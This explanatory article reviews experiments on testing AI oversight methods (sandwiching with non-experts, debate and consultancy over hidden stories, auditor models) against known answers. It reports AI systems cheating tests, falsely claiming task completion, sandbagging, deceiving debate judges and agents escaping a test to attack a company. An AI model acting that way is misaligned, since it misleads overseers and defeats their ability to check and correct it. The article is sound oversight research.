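# Testing whether an oversight method works on tasks where no one knows the right answer

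## Why is it hard to test an oversight method when nobody knows the right answer?

An oversight method is a procedure by which people or weaker AI systems judge, correct or train a more capable AI. The simplest example is an expert who marks the AI's answers. This fails once the AI knows more than the expert, and the search for methods that still work past that point is called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) noted in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that experiments on the problem were awkward because no AI yet broadly exceeded human abilities. That obstacle was always likely to shrink with time. A more persistent obstacle is that oversight matters most on work where nobody knows the right answers, so there is nothing to score the method's results against.

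In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.8, behaved in line with the company's constitution, a document describing the values it intends its models to have. An investigator model held about 1,000 test conversations with Opus 4.8, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored each conversation from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. One dimension was whether the model's behaviour flows "from genuine care for the person and for the world", for which there is no answer key. Opus 4.8 came out best, or level with the best, on all 15. Anthropic warned that the scores might reflect the grader's biases, since a model that reasons like its grader could score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution. The company doubted that this explained much of the result.

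Now suppose that a later model writes the entire safety analysis of its successor, with hundreds of pages of experiments, interpretation and a final estimate of risk. Current practice is close to this. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents already write code and run experiments for the next generation of AI, while people still judge which results to pursue. Reviewers of the analysis could rerun some of the code and recheck some of the statistics, but it would be much harder to check whether the experiments together support the conclusion. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an analysis could be convincing and badly wrong even if no AI meant to deceive anyone.

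Reviewers can also have too much material to read. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when the research nonprofit METR investigated how OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the transcripts were as long as about 10,000 novels. METR had AI agents do much of the reading, and some of them described the attackers' actions too charitably. In its report, quoted in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR warned that these analysis agents "may have made errors that we haven't caught".

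### Approval and correctness

Companies train their models partly on human approval. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their picks, and training then pushes the AI towards answers that the second model scores highly. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" by crowd workers among the ways the company improves its models. Some training doesn't need human opinion, because a program can be run against tests. But where no such test exists, the procedure rewards whatever people believe is right.

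Training an AI on human ratings does little harm as long as raters can tell good work from bad. When they can't judge the work well, training tends to remove the mistakes they notice, because those lower the AI's reward. The mistakes they miss don't lower it, and may even raise it if they make the answer look better. Bowkis and colleagues call this push "optimisation pressure". The errors that remain are disproportionately the ones raters are least likely to catch.

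Current models already show a milder version of this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks for two models from the first half of 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. Testers could count those cases because the tasks were impossible, so any claim of success had to be false. They can't identify false claims this way on an open research question, where a claim of success might be true.

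### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much approval can differ from correctness depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike's *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

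Oversight methods are hard to test on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These have no clear criteria for success, and people's judgement of them is "systematically flawed". The lack of clear criteria alone is not a great obstacle. For example, few people could write down exact rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but almost everyone decides correctly.

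Adding reviewers reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If each of five reviewers errs 30% of the time, at random and independently of the others, their majority verdict is right about 84% of the time, and more reviewers would raise that figure further. But if all five share the same mistaken assumption, they will be wrong together, and a sixth reviewer who shares it won't help. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Correcting that belief took Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905; polling more physicists would not have done it. Physicists could wait for that correction, but a company that releases a dangerous AI because of a mistaken analysis may discover the mistake too late.

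Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical safety research, because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, where the main check is humans thinking about it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that public benchmarks already measure many failures, including deception, so researchers can use a benchmark instead of a fallible person's judgement to tell whether a fix works. This is a fair point about the score, but what the score implies for a model's behaviour in the world is still a judgement, one that Bowkis and colleagues count among the hardest to supervise.

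### Debate, consultancy and critique

Three oversight methods recur in the experiments. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each side is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed alone. The side with the wrong answer has a strong incentive to mislead the judge. Bowman and colleagues consider this useful in a test because even a normally helpful model then behaves like a capable adversary.

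In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline for debate, to test whether adding a second debater helps judges do better.

With AI-written critique, an assistant model points out possible problems in an answer before a person rates it. This better-informed rating then trains the model that wrote the answer. People supervise the assistant in the same way, so its criticisms need checking too.

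All these methods rely at some point on an overseer, the person or model whose judgement counts (in debate experiments, the judge). To test whether a method's help makes that judgement more accurate, someone has to know the correct answers.

### How a stand-in test works

Researchers get round the missing answers by testing on a different task. A stand-in task is one with known answers, which takes the place of the task whose answers nobody knows. The known answers are the ground truth. The test needs three parties:

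- The AI does the work or argues for an answer.
- The overseer gives a verdict without access to the ground truth.
- The tester holds the ground truth and compares the verdicts with it.

The first two roles match the usual picture of the real problem, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as a powerful but "untrusted" model overseen by a weaker but "trusted" judge. The tester has no counterpart in real use.

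Ground truth can come from several sources. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a domain expert can judge but a non-expert cannot, the idea behind a design called sandwiching. They also suggest research problems that scientists solved after the AI's training cutoff. In both cases, the overseer's position is close to that of someone judging a task with no known answer, but the tester can check who was right.

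Hall and Thompson tested newer AI models as overseers, using logs METR had collected of AI agents working on its benchmark tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the logs for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson compared the overseers' verdicts with these labels, which they treated as the ground truth, so an overseer was not penalised for missing something the human reviewers had also missed.

The obvious way to score a test is by the share of correct verdicts, but this can be badly misleading. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, and three overseers must accept or reject each one.

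| Overseer | Right answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Checks, imperfectly | 820 | 60 | 88% |
| Always rejects | 0 | 100 | 10% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. An overseer who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. A second overseer, who checks the answers, is right only 88% of the time but catches 60 of the 100 errors. Raw accuracy ranks the first overseer higher, but anyone relying on the accepted answers is better off with the second, because about 5% of the answers that overseer accepts are wrong (40 of 860), compared with 10% with no checking.

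The arithmetic is general. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and c the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c.

As the AI gets more answers right, catching its errors adds less to the overseer's overall accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, catching every error instead of none adds only one percentage point. Testers therefore need to report the overseer's accuracy on the AI's wrong answers separately from its accuracy on the right ones. They need both figures because an overseer who rejects every answer catches every error but is useless. Testers can also make half the answers right and half wrong, so that an overseer who always agrees scores only 50%. But that score may not reflect accuracy in real use, where the mix of right and wrong answers may be very different.

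Hall and Thompson report that, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, their strongest auditors caught nearly all the cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and around 80% of the cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. How useful these detection rates are depends on how common the misbehaviour is. If one log in 1,000 contained sandbagging, 10,000 logs would yield about 8 true alarms and 500 false ones. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are useful for estimating how often agents misbehave, but do not look feasible where catching nearly every case is very important.

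### From the stand-in to the real task

A score of this kind holds only for the method's tested range, meaning the tasks, difficulty levels, models and overseers on which someone has checked it against ground truth. The safety analysis of a successor model is outside that range by definition, since nobody has the ground truth for it. Relying on the method there means inferring that it still works even though the task, difficulty, model and overseer may all differ from those tested.

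No test can wholly avoid a difference in difficulty between the stand-in task and the real one. A stand-in task needs a known answer, so someone must have been able to find that answer, build it into the task or wait for it to become known. Human reviewers could label METR's logs because they could recognise the kind of misbehaviour in them. The real task may be hard because no one can get its answer in any of these ways.

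The capability gap between the AI and its overseer is another difficulty. Hall and Thompson's newest auditors, such as GPT-6 Astra, came out about a year after METR published its logs, so in that part of the study the overseer was probably more capable than the AI. Scalable oversight concerns cases where the AI is more capable than its overseer. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Engels and colleagues investigated how the chance of successful oversight depends on this gap.

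The subject area may also change. METR's logs record agents working on benchmark tasks, such as building a system that could complete a programming contest problem in Rust. Spotting a rigged scoring function doesn't show that an overseer can weigh ten experiments that share a doubtful assumption. People's blind spots, and their chance of discovering them, differ by field. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where hypotheses are easy to test and errors come to light, with psychology, where this works less well.

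The last factor is how hard the AI has been trained to please the overseer. Most of the sandbagging in METR's logs came from models that had been told to sabotage a task, an instruction the researchers then edited out of the record. Nobody had rewarded those models, over many rounds, for getting past these particular auditors. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and its overseer notices 70 of them. If training on the overseer's verdicts removes exactly those 70, then 30 errors remain and the overseer notices none. The catch rate has fallen from 70% to zero although the overseer is as good as before, and because the overseer now finds no errors, it has good reason to think the AI has become reliable.

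## What do tests with non-experts scored against experts show?

To count the errors an overseer misses, a tester needs someone who can spot them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed using experts for this, in a design Cotra called sandwiching. The AI is more capable at some task than one group of people but less capable than the experts. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the AI, and the experts then mark the result.

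The original example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3's training text included far more medical research than any one doctor could read, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The model had learned to continue text plausibly, so it might answer a question about a symptom as a random internet user would, even when its training text contained the material for a better answer. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. Bowman and colleagues suggest that these non-experts might ask a question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with reasonable-sounding evidence. Doctors would see the advice only at the end. The non-experts are then in roughly the position everyone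 would be in with an AI more capable than any expert, except that here doctors can catch mistakes before they affect a patient.

A sandwiching project needs a trustworthy way to score the result, which can be a panel of experts or an existing answer key. It also needs a model that could do the task better than the people overseeing it. Researchers can recruit overseers who lack training in the field, or restrict capable people, for example by cutting their time. Some debate experiments hide a text from the judge, and other studies use a weaker AI model in place of non-experts. Restricting capable people is easier, but it is less like the real problem, since a person short of time still has all the concepts needed to understand the answer. The task must also leave room for improvement, because if simply asking the model already produces expert-level work, the project can't show that an oversight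 method helps.

The strictest requirement is that experts take no part until the scoring. If non-experts practise on answers that experts have labelled, the method draws on expert knowledge that nobody could supply on the real task. Bowman and colleagues describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it is reliable, and experts then mark the outcome. In the outer loop, researchers use the marks to revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that succeeds on the first attempt at a new task. A high score after many rounds of revision on one task is therefore weaker evidence than a decent score on a task the researchers had never tried.

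### The first test

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022, in a simplified form. Participants chatted with an AI assistant and then decided on an answer, which is about as simple as an oversight method can be. They could not retrain the model, and answer keys took the place of live experts. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation.

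The two tasks were MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions, mostly from practice exams for school, university and professional students, and many of them require specialised knowledge that the participants lacked. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The model received the whole story, but participants had only five minutes per question, which was too short to read it in full.

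The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for being too good at the task, because the design calls for overseers who are weaker than the model. On MMLU, for example, the excluded person scored 84% unaided, while the other four averaged 57%. The researchers acknowledge that these exclusions make it harder to notice cases where the assistant is no help.

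| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the assistant scored much higher on both tasks than the assistant alone or people without it. Individually, they closed a little over half the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and a little under two thirds on QuALITY. The expert scores are rough. The MMLU score is the benchmark makers' estimate of how a committee of experts would do, and the QuALITY "experts" are people with no time limit.

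Participants' confidence is more worrying, because an overseer needs to know when to rely on the AI. With the assistant, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. When the four participants' combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues saw some participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible because they knew too little to object.

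The experiment was also easier than the real problem in one respect. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which tactics worked. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But seeing the answers meant they didn't have to decide when a method was reliable enough to use, which Cotra's design is meant to test.

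### What the people contributed

Participants thought their tactics had helped. On MMLU they learned to trust the assistant's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking for an answer. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the assistant's memory in between to expose inconsistencies. If this cross-examination produced the gains, the same skill might help with oversight on other questions and models.

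Recchia, Mangat and colleagues went back to the transcripts in *Confirmation bias* and found a different pattern on MMLU, where participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the assistant an average of 4.52 messages, and those who ended up with the wrong one had sent 5.60. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model (3.61 messages against 5.80). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model.

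A rough calculation shows how much this rule could achieve. Suppose a person either knows the answer to an MMLU question or guesses blindly among the four options. To score 57% alone, that person must know about 43% of the answers, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57. Now let the person copy the model, which is also right 57% of the time, on every question they don't know. Their accuracy becomes

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

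which is what the participants scored. The close match is partly luck, since the model may well do worse on the questions people don't know, and it did better with more careful prompting. Still, it shows that people could have gained this much without any skill at judging the model's arguments.

The message counts don't prove that people behaved this way. Hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes whatever tactics people used, so cross-examination may have helped even though people made more mistakes in long conversations. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the rule may explain some of the gain.

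The distinction matters because the rule stops working as models improve. A person who follows it does better than the model only on questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. In the calculation above, those make up 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18% of all questions, which is the whole gain from 57% to 75%. As models get more of these questions right, this share shrinks towards zero. Eventually all the model's remaining errors are on questions the person can't answer, where following the rule means agreeing with the model. The person then accepts every error, even though the team's overall accuracy may be higher than before.

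This explanation doesn't fit the QuALITY results. Participants hadn't read the stories and didn't have time to, so they could have known little about them beforehand. Right and wrong answers also came after almost the same number of messages, 4.53 and 4.54. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people working alone scored 49% when guessing would have given them 25%, so they must have learned something by skimming. But the tactics that participants reported on QuALITY look more like real oversight. They asked the assistant for a quotation that supported its answer, then looked for it in the story. A reader with five minutes can check a quotation far more easily than find one. This approach could still work with a more capable model as long as the evidence is short and the overseer can understand it. Those conditions are hard to meet for a legal argument or a conclusion drawn from fifty experiments.

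### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to find out what people can do on subjects they don't know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine (mainly surgery) and Lojban, an artificial language. Each had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would get 75% of them right, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. An oversight method therefore has to beat 75%, the score a participant would get by agreeing with the AI on every question.

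In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Their initial accuracy was 55%, barely better than guessing. Half of them simply talked to the model, using tips from the 2022 study, and reached 69%. This was significantly worse than the 75% the model scored alone, so on balance their own judgement lowered accuracy. The other half first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, and reached 73%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the model's score.

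The results were more encouraging than the overall figures on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones that need an overseer. People who had read both arguments were more accurate on these questions, according to the longer version of *Confirmation bias*. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than their main results, but other researchers found a similar pattern when they used weak AI models as judges.

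Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the correct answer when the participant asked. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model that deceives competently, or on one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

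The second experiment gave people a better chance. The 106 participants were freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and finally spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to check its answer.

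The extra guidance didn't help. People who had it scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and agreeing with GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%. In the first of two waves of participants, the group with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, Recchia and colleagues paid a $15 bonus for most correct answers and told people they could take longer, and the disadvantage disappeared. The guidance itself was part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the guidance's suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

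Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers as they researched them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many treated finding no evidence against an answer as support for it. One participant in *Confirmation bias*, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Someone who wouldn't recognise a contrary rule on the page learns much less from failing to find one than a lawyer does. The bonus for correct answers didn't remove this effect.

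An extra group of ten people answered the same questions using only web searches, without seeing any AI answer, and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, though two others scored only 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and ten is too few to conclude much. But if the average is about right, searching alone, GPT-4 alone and the two together all reached roughly the same accuracy. Two sources that make different mistakes ought to do better together. One possible reason they didn't is that participants in the main experiment saw GPT-4's answer before they began to search. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem, and they found some support for this in their own participants' notes.

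*Confirmation bias* summarises Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which gives similar grounds for caution. People and AI together typically beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Every sandwiching experiment deliberately pairs people with an AI that is better at the task than they are, as does scalable oversight in general.

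Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested simple methods on questions with two options, using models from 2023. Stronger methods, such as a debate over several rounds, might do better, and so might expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate. A current model would probably write better research guidance, but its wrong answers might also be more persuasive.

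The experiments do give later tests a baseline. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing new methods with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers. In much earlier work on consultancy, researchers made the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score only 50%. Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI and much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

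### A newer sandwich with a fuzzier task

Cotra had in mind tasks that, unlike multiple-choice questions, have no simple scoring rule. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to those, specifying a website. People now often ask an AI for software in a sentence or two, without the expertise to say exactly what they need or to inspect what they get. The sandwich consists of a user with no software training, an AI that writes a detailed requirements document, and an evaluator who scores the document against what the user really wanted.

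The method breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the AI asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user may also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The AI records the preference, revises the remaining questions, and moves to the next decision. After the last decision, it writes the document. The score is the share of the user's requirements that the document meets.

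The average score rose from 50% after an ordinary conversation to 67% with the method for GPT-5, from 57% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 36% to 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues report the Gemini increase in their summary as a 54% improvement, which overstates the method's benefit because ordinary conversation had lowered Gemini's score. Gemini scored 46% when it wrote the document without asking the user anything, so the relative gain over no conversation is closer to 19%. For Claude, the gain over no conversation is only two percentage points, from 60% to 62%.

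In the main results, AI models also play both human parts, with one simulating the user and another doing the scoring. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated users against real ones, and human judges also preferred the websites built with their method, so the gains probably don't come only from the simulation. A larger difference from Cotra's proposal is that the simulated user has the complete list of requirements. The experiment therefore measures how well an AI can draw out what someone wants. That is a useful part of oversight, but it differs from the medical case, where the doctor knows something the overseer doesn't. A patient can say which side effects they would accept without knowing that the recommended dose is wrong.

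### Experts as the answer key

One commenter on Cotra's post objected that any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback was doomed. Such projects may even give the most impressive demonstrations, since training on approval favours work that looks good. The commenter made an exception for sandwiching and found it the most promising part of the proposal, because the experts can see what the overseers missed.

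Without answer keys, both experiments would have looked like successes. In the 2022 study, people became much more confident with an assistant's help, and in the later one, careful research strengthened participants' trust in GPT-4. Scoring their answers against the keys showed how often that confidence was misplaced.

The reader was still pessimistic and saw an 80% chance that nobody would solve the sandwich problem in a general way without major conceptual progress. Someone replied that little work had been done on the problem, so nobody yet knew how hard it was. The reader answered that very similar problems already provided plenty of evidence, and gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together. The owner knows the business and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract. People have had this problem for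 centuries and, in the reader's view, have no good solution in practice. Five years later, there is still little evidence from AI, but these studies do not refute the reader's pessimism.

Scoring against experts protects a test only from mistakes that experts can recognise. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives an extreme example from online marketing. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors to see which performs better. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of running such tests, tried to predict the results of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and their most confident predictions did no better. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. Yet the practitioners agreed so strongly that the fifteen of them provided about as much independent information as two people.

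Suppose these practitioners had been the experts in a sandwiching experiment. A method that led beginners to the practitioners' majority verdict on every test would have scored 100%, even though those verdicts were right 48% of the time. Marketing may be an unusually bad case, because the look of a page may not contain enough information to predict how visitors will behave. Doctors see whether their patients recover, which corrects at least some of their beliefs. But the example shows why the source of the answer key matters, because visitors' behaviour revealed an error that asking more experts would not have. In a field where results arrive slowly or never, a researcher who scores a method against experts can't tell whether it leads people to the truth or to the profession's shared assumptions.

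Experts may also disagree without any of them being mistaken. Another commenter on Cotra's post thought sandwiching suited medical advice, where people largely agree on what good advice is, but not moral advice, where they don't. If the non-experts and the experts hold different values, a method that brings the non-experts' answers closer to the experts' hasn't necessarily corrected any mistakes.

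This design also stops working once a model is better at a task than the best specialists, because no group is left to do the marking. Cotra foresaw this and argued that researchers could do most of the work before that point. If one method worked in several fields, for overseers at several levels of ability, and without using anything from the experts, there would be no particular reason for it to fail when the model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

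None of these studies included the tests needed for that argument. Bowman and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues each compared ways of helping non-experts, but neither team repeated its test with beginners, graduates and specialists to see whether the benefit held at each level. Even if it did, the experts marking the answers would count any error they shared with all three groups as correct.

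## What do debates over withheld texts and answers show?

A tester can avoid relying on experts by artificially creating a knowledge gap between the AI and its overseer, usually by hiding a short story from the overseer and asking questions about it. Any careful reader of the story can write the answer key, and the overseer can be anyone who hasn't read it.

Researchers have used this design mainly to test debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so a debater's best strategy would be to tell the truth. Most experiments since have compared how often judges pick the right answer after a debate, after hearing one side, and with no help.

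### One trial, step by step

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people in every role. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. The researchers kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time.

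One QuALITY question asks what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot who is about to retire. The right answer is that Si didn't expect to be a celebrity at the Kudos Room, an exclusive bar. The wrong answer is Si's behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. For an earlier experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each answer. Under the rules of Michael and colleagues, a debate on this question would go like this:

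1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and gives each a probability. Without the story, that will be close to 50% each.
2. The debaters, who have the story, write their opening statements at the same time. Each statement can have 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge sees which quotations match the story word for word.
3. The Kudos Room debater quotes Si's confusion when a woman at the bar notices his space pilot's pin. The banquet debater quotes a line in which Si "would have preferred something a bit more tangible" than the watch, and argues that he cares little for prestige.
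4. The judge can question either debater and then updates the probabilities. The judge either stops there or pays a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters answer each other.
5. When the judge stops, everyone learns the right answer and receives a score.

Both quotations are genuine, but the Kudos Room debater can reply that wanting a better present is an odd sign of humility. The judge can follow this objection without knowing the rest of the story.

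The judge's score is

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stops at 90% after two extra rounds scores about −0.25 if that answer is right and −3.42 if it is wrong. One who stays at 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges therefore do best by reporting what they really believe. The penalty also discourages them from asking for quotations until they have read most of the story, which would remove the gap that the test depends on. Debaters score higher the more probability the judge gives to their side, whether or not it is the right one.

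In consultancy, the single advocate has twice the space and argues for the right answer half the time.

### The early results

The first experiments found no benefit. Parrish and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each passage, and seeing an argument for each answer didn't make them more accurate. The writers worked separately, so none could make a reply like the one about the watch. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments.

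The next two studies had better results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. They wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
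| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Michael and colleagues didn't test judges without help, but in 91% of debates the judge's starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%. When people argued, judges were right ten percentage points more often with debate than with consultancy, a barely statistically significant difference. Debate had no benefit when GPT-4 argued, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. Consultancy looks safer than it is when the consultant is bad at deceiving judges, so these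 tests need debaters who can deceive.

Khan and colleagues also found that as arguments became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The improvement in debates is encouraging, because an oversight method needs to keep working as AI improves. The researchers also didn't need an answer key to produce it, since they selected arguments only for how well they might persuade a judge.

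### Quotations or reasoning

The main threat to the validity of these experiments is that hiding the story gives the AI information the judge doesn't have. Debate may help simply because it shows the judge the relevant lines, and a good search tool might do the same. That would be useful, but it wouldn't help much with an AI-written safety analysis, where reviewers can read the evidence but struggle to tell whether it supports the conclusion.

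Parrish and colleagues found some direct evidence for this worry. Some of their workers saw only the passage, some also saw quotations the writers had chosen, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. The quotations raised accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't raise it further.

But the amount of quotation can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with debaters. Dishonest consultants could leave out the lines that mattered, and 52% of the mistakes in consultancy happened at least partly because judges failed to get key evidence from them. If a debater leaves out an awkward line, the opponent can quote it. So debate seems to improve the selection of evidence, but this doesn't show that it helps a judge who already has all the evidence.

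A real quotation can also mislead. In one small experiment with AI models, the debaters argued about three invented worlds that the judge knew nothing about. The judge could check particular claims by asking another model that had descriptions of the worlds. The dishonest debater won 1.9% of the time with no checks, 8.8% with one, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. A smaller judge model also did worse with a few checks than with none, and its error rate rose from 18.6% with no checks to 26.1% with two.

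The stronger judge mostly went wrong by checking a nearly true claim from the honest debater. In one case, it asked whether the text said that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The checker should have answered that the text didn't address this, but it answered "no", which made the honest debater seem to be lying. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of the argument.

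A better checker would prevent some of these errors. The 98% accuracy of a judge with no knowledge of the worlds is also suspicious. The dishonest debaters may have been unconvincing, or the wording of the answers may have revealed which were true. Still, confirming one fact can easily make a whole argument seem more reliable than it is, and people make this mistake too.

### When the judge sees everything

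The alternative is a capability asymmetry, in which the AI and the judge see the same material but the AI is better at the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of gap using nine sets of questions, three with an article hidden from the judge and six with nothing hidden, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four AI models of different strengths judged.

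When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except the weakest, but every judge did better still when it could read the article itself. When nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy but was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. On the text questions, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both Gemini 1.5 Pro and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debates between copies of itself, which left no capability gap to overcome.

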